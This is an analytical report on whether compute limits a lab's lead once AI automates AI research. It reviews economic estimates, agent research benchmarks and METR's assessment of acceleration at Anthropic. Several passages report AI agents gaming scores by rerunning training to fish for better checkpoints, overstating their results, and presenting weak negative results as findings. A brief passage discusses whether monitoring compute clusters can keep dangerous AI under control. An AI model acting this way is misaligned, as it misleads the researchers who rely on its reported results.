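Whitfill and Wu also ran the regressions on parts of the data and with other methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Data or method | Observations | σ, counting chips | σ, counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full data | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
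| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Different price of compute | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The near-frontier estimate stays close to or below zero throughout, though every row relies on the same one-third assumption. The estimate that counts chips is less stable. From 2020 onwards, the years most like the present, it is within one standard error of 1.

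An error of constant size has little effect on σ, because the constant in the equation absorbs it. An error that grows or shrinks over time is more serious. Compute became cheaper over the whole period, and the regression makes no separate allowance for time, so it attributes other trends to the fall in prices. The method implies that OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent around $1 billion on it in 2024 alone. If this gap has widened over time, research compute grew faster than the data show, and the σ of 2.58 is too low.

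The other weaknesses could bias the estimate of σ in either direction. Labs probably hired many non-research staff when they began selling products. If so, total headcount overstates the growth of research staff, which makes the estimate too low. AI labs also pay staff largely in shares, which have risen sharply in value. If total pay rose faster than salaries as a result, the estimate is too high. Only about half of the observations use pay figures from company accounts, though DeepMind's figures, which are the best, produce a similar estimate on their own.

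Pay and compute prices also depend on what the labs do. If researchers learn to make better use of compute, a lab may both pay them more and give them more chips, which would look like substitution in the regression. Whitfill and Wu therefore used local wages for skilled workers as an *instrument*, a variable that affects a lab's pay but should not otherwise affect its choice between people and chips. The results barely changed, but the instrument only helps with wages, and most of the change in relative prices came from chips. The instrument is also weak in the near-frontier version, where it scores 9.9 on the usual test of strength, against a customary minimum of 10.

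Whitfill and Wu first posted the work on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers questioned whether labs minimise costs. One reader guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output by half, while doubling its chips would raise it by only 18%, yet the company spends more on chips than on researchers. A lab might spend this way because it can train only so many new staff at once, because it wants chips for serving customers, or because it gets chips through an investment deal instead of at market prices. Whitfill and Wu agreed that costs like these would bias their estimate, especially if they changed over time.

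The 0.89 in the table's last row also comes from the discussion. Better algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, so the price of useful compute has fallen faster than the price of chips. Whitfill and Wu assumed that algorithmic efficiency, A, doubled every eight months and replaced w/r with Aw/r. The paper describes the result as qualitatively similar, although 0.89 is below 1 and the original estimate was above it. A value of 0.89 would still put the ceiling at more than 300 times today's effort, again with equal weights.

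But this correction is incomplete. If each chip does A times as much work, the lab also has A times as much useful compute, so the left side of the equation should be ln(AK/L). If all these quantities grew at steady rates, correcting both sides gives a σ of about 1.5. Labs were spending a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, so a steeper fall in the price of useful compute can't make compute a complement to research labour. The near-frontier estimate doesn't change, because A cancels out there.

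### Figures from manufacturing

The sceptics' figure of 0.7 for σ comes from the economists Oberfield and Raval, who in 2014 estimated how easily capital and labour replace each other in US manufacturing. Davidson had heard of a wider range of estimates, which corresponds to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87, but he names no studies for either end of that range. None of these estimates uses data on research work.

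Most such estimates measure how output responds within about a year, whereas a σ of 1 describes long-run economic growth well, as Davidson's note for Forethought points out. Whitfill and Wu's data span a decade in which labs changed their methods many times, which may partly explain why their first estimate is so much higher than those for factories.

The short-run figure might seem right for a leader only a year ahead, unless AI researchers can reorganise their work around scarce chips within weeks, as Davidson thinks they might.

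### What researchers expect

Davidson's figure of six for a lab where everyone matches the best employee comes from a survey in *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the AI 2027 scenario. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The exact median was 6.25, and better choice of experiments alone accounted for a factor of 3.25.

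That second number matters more for compute share because it measures how much more a lab could learn from the same chips. But real labs already employ some of their best people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland count only 2.5 of the 6.25 as available. They also assume that AI could improve on the best humans by another two jumps of 3.25 times each, or about tenfold in total. Nobody has observed an improvement of this kind.

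Kokotajlo and Lifland also draw on two informal polls about compute. Of 185 people on Twitter, the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to speed up their research by a factor between 1.2 and 2, probably near the top of that range. Six AI safety researchers gave a median of 1.18, and thought that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 0.6 times their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 0.6 to 0.4 for frontier labs, whose work needs more compute. If 0.4 is right, a follower with two thirds of the leader's chips and equally good human staff would progress at about 85% of the leader's speed. The gap would be larger after automation, because the researchers would also run on chips.

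The six researchers' two answers together imply values for both parameters of the CES function: a σ of about 0.63 and a weight on compute of about 0.12. Compute and labour would then be complements, but the ceiling would still be about 38 times today's effort because compute has so little weight. Small changes in the answers would move the ceiling a lot. If the median gain from ten times the compute had been 1.3 instead of 1.18, the ceiling would be about 200 times today's effort.

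Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* draws on March 2024 interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined 30 AI copies of each colleague, all working 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its recent rate. According to the published summary, they thought experiments would probably be a bottleneck, but that AI researchers could learn much more from limited compute. They guessed overall progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how unsure they were.

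Kokotajlo and Lifland put the average of these answers at about 5. They double it to 10 for software alone, because about half of recent progress came from more training compute. That figure fits the CES formula with ρ = −0.2, but it also fits a model with no ceiling in which parallel researchers duplicate one another's work. One therefore can't tell from the interviews whether a ceiling exists.

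The answers also depend on how the question is asked. When the five estimated each source of speed-up separately, such as better debugging or smaller experiments, the product of their figures averaged about 14. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own forecast for AI that matches the best human researchers also varied with the method. Combining separate estimates for each source gave a speed-up of 417, which they thought too high, while two methods based on surveys gave 26 and 24. They settled on 25. All of these numbers are higher than the ceiling of 5.7 that the manufacturing figure implies, but they rest on the intuitions of a few people, several of them friends of the forecasters.

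### What would settle it

Whitfill and Wu call their earlier findings inconclusive in a later paper with Cunningham and colleagues. They say it is still unclear whether labs need more experiment compute as their training runs grow, which is where the two regressions differ.

A randomised trial would avoid the problems with prices. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each innovates. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both labour and compute across teams inside the labs. Because this is expensive, they suggest using AI labour in place of people. A still cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled.

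The managers' answers could be used to test whether researchers and compute are complements. They are if the gain from doubling researchers, multiplied by the gain from doubling compute, is less than the gain from doubling both. But doubling is too small a change to show much. With equal weights, doubling the researchers would multiply effort by 1.38 if σ is 0.7 and by 1.41 if σ is 1, a difference no manager could detect. Having a hundred times the researchers would multiply effort by about 4 if σ is 0.7 and about 10 if σ is 1. A lab could not hire a hundred times as many people for a trial, but it could run a hundred times as many AI agents, which would make the difference easier to detect.

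Such a trial would have to include large experiments. If every team had a small budget, the trial would measure how well research labour replaces compute in small experiments, but it would not test the sceptics' point about the frontier. Ho and Whitfill note that few organisations have enough compute to test ideas at frontier scale. As a cheaper check, they suggest looking at whether advances come mainly from the labs with the most compute or repeatedly from the same few researchers. σ might also fall as labour becomes more abundant, in which case a leader could pull ahead quickly at first and then slow down.

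Better records would help too. Cunningham and colleagues ask labs to publish what they spend each year on experiments and on running models for research, and to separate researchers from engineers in their staff figures. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes on running models. METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026) credits labs with releasing a lot of useful data on automated research in the first half of 2026, but says they could publish much more. With yearly figures for experiments and final training runs, researchers could replace the fixed ratio of one third and see for the first time whether staff are more productive at labs that run more near-frontier experiments.

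## Controlled tests of what automated researchers achieve with a limited compute budget

In 2026 several groups gave AI agents a research problem and a fixed budget, and measured how far the agents got. These tests are much smaller than the trials Ho and Whitfill have in mind, but they show what currently holds automated researchers back. Other experiments bear on whether a lab short of chips can learn what it needs from small training runs.

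### Inventing a method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval gives an AI model a problem that a recent human-written paper solved, without letting it see the paper. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. The models had to invent a technique for *post-training*, the stage in which a developer refines a model that has already learned to predict text. The human solution was SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). The usual methods train a model on coding or maths problems using only whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed.

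GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing baseline. But the method slowed training, and with equal training time, the part of it that followed the rules achieved 15%. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

More chips would probably not have helped much. Both models used some of their budget to repeat nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which Fable 5 described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Sol's small gain seems to have come from earlier methods it had already learned.

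The models were limited by their skill in carrying out and interpreting experiments, as well as by a lack of ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out before Epoch finished its write-up, both showed signs of having learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to implement SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 did not match the SDPO paper's result even when Epoch gave it the paper.

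In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a less defined task. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, and further credit for GPUs. The papers' human authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would conference submissions and rejected both, giving overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

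The main limit here was judgement. The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, presented weak negative results as findings, and dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

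Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, though the amount of unspent credit doesn't depend on their judgment.

### Problems with a score

AI agents do much better when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents worked on correcting ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each fault, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared their results. Each proposed method got about half an hour of training on one H200, a newer version of the H100, and the resulting model was scored on benchmarks. The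 best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains held on benchmarks the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours on ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts.

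The agents seem to have won by making many attempts. They did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea, and their scores kept rising even though their methods did not become more varied. Chips might eventually limit this kind of research, since every attempt needs a training run. But 150 half-hour runs take only about 75 GPU-hours, and the models in Epoch's test achieved little with forty times as much.

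The same models show the same contrast in the *NanoGPT speedrun*, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 attempts by 18 models at a version of the contest. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%, whereas in Epoch's test they achieved 2% and 15% of the human gain, respectively. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI systems might get better at optimising for research benchmarks without getting better at broader tasks, and Fable 5's results fit that description.

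A leading lab could currently get more out of its chips by improving its AI researchers' judgement, and its share of the world's compute would not stop it from doing so. Chips could still become the main limit once judgement improves. These tests could hardly have detected such a limit, because they used problems chosen to fit a small budget.

### Changing the model and the budget

No published experiment varies AI labour and experiment compute separately, which is what an estimate of σ requires. Two studies come close.

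METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that varied only the quality of the AI. METR randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, which means they progressed 1.8 times as fast. The pilot did not test whether this advantage would shrink if chips were scarcer.

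The other study is FrontierML, a benchmark from Induction Labs that gives agents 12 hours on each of 21 machine learning tasks and a budget to spend on compute and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models as Tests Expose Monitoring Gaps* (2026) gives scores for Claude Opus 5.5 and for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model.

| Model | Score with $10 | Score with $200 |
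|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 25.5 | 29.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.4 | 58.8 |

Opus with $10 scored far higher than Kimi with $200, so over this range a better researcher more than made up for a smaller budget. Switching from Kimi to Opus at $10 multiplied the score by 1.78, while raising Kimi's budget to $200 multiplied it by 1.16. Making both changes multiplied the score by 2.31, which is more than the product of the separate gains (2.07) because Opus gained more from the extra money. By the test suggested earlier for managers' answers, AI labour and budget are therefore complements.

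That is weak evidence about σ. A benchmark score is not a quantity of research effort, and a different scoring method could change the result. The wallet also pays for data, only two models are tested, and even the larger budget is tiny.

### Gains that grow with scale

Small runs can stand in for near-frontier experiments only if the improvements they reveal carry over to large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues studied whether the main advances in language models between 2012 and 2023 carry over in this way in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

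They measure the value of a new algorithm with a function f(C). If the old algorithm needs compute C to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). A small run accurately measures the gain at larger scales if f is the same for every C, but understates it if f rises with C.

Their first experiments were *ablations*, in which researchers remove one improvement from a model and measure how much more compute it then needs. Most improvements to a small model's components or training each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiply to 21.7, but all the improvements together reduced the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. Including published estimates for advances they did not test, such as better data, raises the total to about 76, equivalent to a gain of about 1.5 times a year over eleven years.

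Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. When they extended this trend to the compute that notable models used in 2023, they estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers had improved efficiency by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data added a factor of 3.7, and all other improvements together added a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. An earlier estimate of 22,000 would be about 2.5 times a year over the same period.

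Some measured progress may therefore be a by-product of growing compute. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the compute used for notable models grows 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, even if nobody invents anything new, ever larger Transformers gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to the LSTM, though nothing relative to earlier Transformers. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would not make this kind of progress, however many automated researchers it had.

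Scale-dependent algorithms favour big developers over small ones, but give a lab only a modest advantage over a rival of similar size. If f rises by 63% whenever compute rises 4.1-fold, a leader with 1.5 times its follower's compute (15% of the world's total against 10%, for example) gets only about 15% more from the same innovation. A lab with a thousandth of the leader's compute would get about an eleventh as much as the leader.

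A small test can give researchers the wrong answer. Suppose a new design is 5 times as compute-efficient as the old one at the frontier, and this advantage shrinks at smaller scales at the same rate as the Transformer's. At a thousandth of frontier scale, the new design would be 0.46 times as efficient. It would need about twice as much compute as the old one, so a researcher who ran only that test would reject it.

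### Predicting large runs from small ones

Testing at several sizes can prevent this mistake. At a hundred-thousandth, a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of frontier scale, the new design's factor would be 0.09, 0.21 and 0.46. The factor more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute, and extrapolating this trend gives 5 at the frontier. These runs and matching runs of the old design would use about 0.2% of the compute of one frontier run. Gundlach and colleagues found the Transformer's growing advantage in a similar way, using models far smaller than any in commercial use. Abundant AI labour could run and analyse many such series of tests.

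But small errors in the trend grow large over a thousandfold gap. If the lab's estimate of the slope were a quarter too low or too high, the lab would predict a factor of 2.7 or 9 instead of 5. A lab might therefore still need a few large runs to decide which promising designs to adopt.

Researchers have made a serious error of this kind before. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues used relatively small runs to work out how a developer should divide extra compute between larger models and more data, and they recommended too little data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting this error accounts for the factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, if developers had followed the advice. Later researchers attributed the error partly to the small size of the models and partly to choices that more careful researchers might have avoided, such as leaving some parameters out of the count. Better AI researchers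 might therefore need fewer large runs to catch such errors, although researchers did need larger runs to find this one.

Other evidence suggests that scale matters less than this. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, is the source of the 22,000 estimate. They fitted statistical models to published results and found that improvements which grow with scale had contributed very little. If they are right, small tests are a good guide to what happens at larger scale. But in historical data, better algorithms and larger compute budgets tend to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Direct experiments avoid this problem, though those of Gundlach and colleagues were small, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap.

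Their results also suggest that small runs are enough for most research ideas, since the post-2017 improvements to Transformers that they tested were worth about the same at every size. But the two advances whose value grew with size made up 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. A lab that relied on small runs could therefore miss the few improvements that matter most.

These findings concern the first stage of training and stop in 2023, so they leave out more recent gains from reinforcement learning. In post-training, an experiment on a large model can take little compute. Chen and colleagues found that methods developed on models of 2 to 7 billion parameters still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 post-train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version came close to the released model's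 scores on the ten faults. This work weakens the claim that only near-frontier experiments count, at least for faults that a benchmark can measure, but it doesn't help a lab choose the design of its next large model.

### Days of work and months of work

All these tests are short compared with the year's head start in the growth models. In Prime Intellect's runs, Fable 5 closed about 41% of the gap to the human record in one day and 82% in 8.7 days, so a one-day test would have missed half of its progress. Bespoke Labs gave agents 29 research tasks lasting 24 hours each and found that the ranking of the AI models changed with the length of time it measured.

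More time does not always favour AI. In an older METR evaluation, agents running models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat human experts when both had two hours, but the experts did better when both had eight. Current models can work usefully for much longer, but the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study stopped making important improvements to their papers before their time ran out.

The number of agents also matters. A lab with 100,000 chips delivers 3,000 GPU-hours in under two minutes, so it could run about 800 projects the size of Owen and Bye's every day. If one project in a thousand produced something as good as SDPO, the lab would have five or six such discoveries a week, but it would have to pick them out of about 5,600 reports. Both models in Epoch's test overstated their results, and checking such claims takes further training runs, so poor judgement would increase the lab's need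 for chips.

Thousands of agents might also repeat one another's work. The agents in Chen and colleagues' main experiment shared a forum and a leaderboard to avoid this, but only five worked on each problem. The growth models represent duplication with the exponent λ, and no test of this size can establish its value for a workforce of thousands.

The tests also leave out the feedback loop, because each kept its agents on the same model throughout. They measure how productive one generation of AI researchers is, but the leader's advantage would depend on how much each generation improves the next.

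## Records from inside AI companies

The leading AI companies already use each generation of models to help build the next, so the feedback loop that small tests leave out is running there at full scale. Outsiders long knew little about how fast the loop was running or how many chips it took. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published some of their internal figures, and Anthropic let METR examine others that it kept secret.

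### How labs divide their compute

Epoch AI estimates that only about 10% of OpenAI's 2024 research compute went into final training runs, which would leave about nine times as much for experiments and other research. That is enough for 90 test runs, each a tenth the size of the year's final runs combined, or 900 runs a hundredth the size. For the same company and year, Whitfill and Wu used a ratio of experiment to training compute of one third, which would allow only about three test runs at a tenth of the size. Company accounts probably count many trial runs as training, which would explain part of this 27-fold gap, but the number of near-frontier experiments remains very uncertain.

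If Epoch AI is right, a difference in compute share affects experiments much more than final models. A lab with two thirds of the leader's compute can match the leader's final training run by spending 15% of its compute on it, compared with the leader's 10%. The smaller lab then has 63% as much compute for research as the leader. The leader can't gain much by neglecting final training, because moving that 10% into experiments would increase its research compute by only a ninth.

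In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that the public be able to track how much AI research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how labs allocate compute. Anthropic included a snapshot of its own figures, and it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. Extrapolating from the automation data, Benjamin Todd expected Claude to lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and considered nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The compute figures are more relevant to how far ahead a lab can get, but a snapshot cannot show how progress changes when a lab reallocates its compute.

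### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR.

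Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's analysis of Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

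Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of unreleased models rule out a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Released models alone could be read that way, with the jump coming at Claude Mythos, a more powerful line of models. The unreleased models' scores also raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone makes progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life."

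The pace of AI progress has nearly doubled before without much help from automated researchers. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index started rising 90% faster in April 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and labs turned to reinforcement learning. A new training method can apparently speed up progress as much as METR attributes to automation, which is a reason to treat the 80% figure with care. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the recent doubling comes on top of the earlier one.

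METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Readers can't check either judgement because Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

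METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models for the work. One member of the team had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work.

Anthropic made the redactions to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This is some evidence that chips are not the main thing rivals lack, because if they were, such information would do little for them.

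Anthropic's estimate had been close to METR's for months. The company's risk report, published in August, put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. Anthropic's safety policy defines a twofold speed-up as dramatic acceleration if AI is a plausible cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early warning threshold.

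### How much faster the researchers must be

If overall progress doubles while training compute grows at its usual rate, research labour must have increased by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Suppose effective compute used to grow tenfold a year, about 3.3-fold from more training compute and threefold from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, all the extra growth has to come from algorithms. For overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast, algorithms must improve about 24-fold a year instead of threefold, which is 2.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Cotra estimates that for overall progress to be twice as fast, algorithmic progress must be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She widens this range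 to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes a Cobb-Douglas function that weights the two equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or four- to ninefold for a two- to threefold speed-up. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and human staff and compute aren't growing any faster to compensate. She therefore guesses that AI now has to multiply research labour by about ten. Staff at Anthropic have informally reported a factor of about twelve from using internal models.

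However, the sceptics' case depends on a ceiling on research effort, which Cobb-Douglas lacks. The table compares Cobb-Douglas with ρ = −0.4, the value from manufacturing, which puts the ceiling at 5.7 times today's research effort. The table uses the growth rates from the example above, treats research effort as the speed of algorithmic progress, and keeps experiment compute on its old trend. It leaves out Cotra's allowance for ideas running out faster.

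| Overall progress, compared with before | Algorithmic progress | Labour needed at ρ = 0 | Labour needed at ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 1.5 times | 2.0 times | 4.2 times | 5.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.9 times | 8.3 times | 19 times |
| 2.8 times | 4.8 times | 23 times | 760 times |

Twelve times the labour would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast without a ceiling and about 1.75 times as fast with the ceiling that Erdil and Barnett had in mind. Both figures lie well inside METR's interval, so Anthropic's acceleration is consistent with that ceiling. It is less consistent with much lower ones. At ρ = −1, algorithmic progress can at most double, but METR's central estimate requires it to be 2.9 times as fast. The estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers, would be consistent even with the ceiling at ρ = −1.

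The factor of twelve is also uncertain. In the second quarter of 2026, the average Anthropic engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2021–2024, a figure that Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain." Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the same figure in several standard economic models, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. All of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree. If the true factor were only two, overall progress would be about 1.2 times as fast with or without the ceiling, and something else would have to explain most of the acceleration.

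### Training compute is not experiment compute

More experiments could be that explanation. METR's finding concerns training compute, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI uses only a small part of its research chips for final training. METR's summary of the data it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, lists compute for pretraining and reinforcement learning but not for experiments.

In the strictest version of the argument from compute share, a model by Whitfill and colleagues, only experiment compute improves algorithms. For this model to account for an overall acceleration of 1.9, Anthropic would have needed at least 2.9 times as much experiment compute as its old trend implied, and more if parallel experiments partly duplicate one another.

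If Anthropic divides its compute as OpenAI did, it could not have freed that much compute by shrinking its final training runs. It would have had to take chips from customers or buy many more. It increased its total compute faster than the industry did in 2025, so this is possible. But METR's staff, who saw evidence that the public has not seen, still gave AI most of the credit.

### Under 10^26 operations

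In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan also reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs 10^26 operations in about a month.

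How much we can learn from this about frontier models depends on which models Kaplan meant. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, takes him to mean Anthropic's frontier models in general and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. The post argues that, if that is what he meant, plans to control dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters face a serious problem, because smaller clusters might soon be enough to develop it.

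Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that because Kaplan said "most", the largest models, Mythos and Fable, and probably Opus 5.5, could have used more compute. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and Anthropic's methods have since become about three times as efficient, he reasoned, an equally good model would take about 10^26 today. He also guessed that Anthropic's next, larger model would take about 1.5 × 10^27. On these guesses, better algorithms let Anthropic match an older model with less compute, but it still uses larger training runs to surpass it.

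A training run of 3 × 10^26 operations would occupy a cluster of 100,000 H100s for only about three months. A developer far smaller than the leader could carry out such a run if it knew the leader's methods. If final training takes a tenth of the leader's research compute, a rival with a tenth as much research compute could match the leader's final runs by using all of it for final training.

Such a rival would have no chips left to discover its own methods. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his emphasis on algorithms if labs use most of their chips to find better ones. When analysts divide progress between algorithms and training compute, they credit a new method to algorithms even if it took thousands of training runs to find. So a large contribution from algorithms doesn't show that AI research now relies on thinking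 instead of chips.

### OpenAI's loss curve

Kaplan was responding to *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that labs compare their models by *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

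OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. Reducing loss from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the old rate and about one year at the new rate.

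This doesn't mean that OpenAI's overall progress is seven times as fast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. Yet GPT-5.2 was far more capable. Nearly all of OpenAI's gains in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve comes partly from how the loss was measured. OpenAI acknowledges that it held out little data. It also changed how it divides text into pieces with GPT-4o, which may have affected the comparison.

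OpenAI's figures also don't show how much of the fall in loss came from better algorithms rather than larger training runs. Pachocki thinks a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests he credits new methods with much of the recent fall. Researchers could test whether he is right if OpenAI published each model's training compute alongside its loss.

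The curve is still useful evidence about leads, because it suggests that Anthropic is not accelerating alone. If two labs speed up together, neither necessarily gains time on the other, but each month of lead gives a larger advantage in algorithmic efficiency. A lab six months behind has algorithms 1.7 times less efficient than the leader's when efficiency grows threefold a year, and 4.9 times less efficient when it grows 24-fold. If everyone else were six months behind, a leader with the same 15% of the world's compute in both cases would have 0.31 times the rest of the world's effective compute in the first and 0.86 times in the second.

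### If the chips had stopped growing

Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed while its training compute grew no faster than before. This counts against compute being a tight limit at present, since a lab that could no longer benefit from extra labour could not have gained so much from automation. It is much weaker evidence about what a lab could do with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's compute was still growing quickly.

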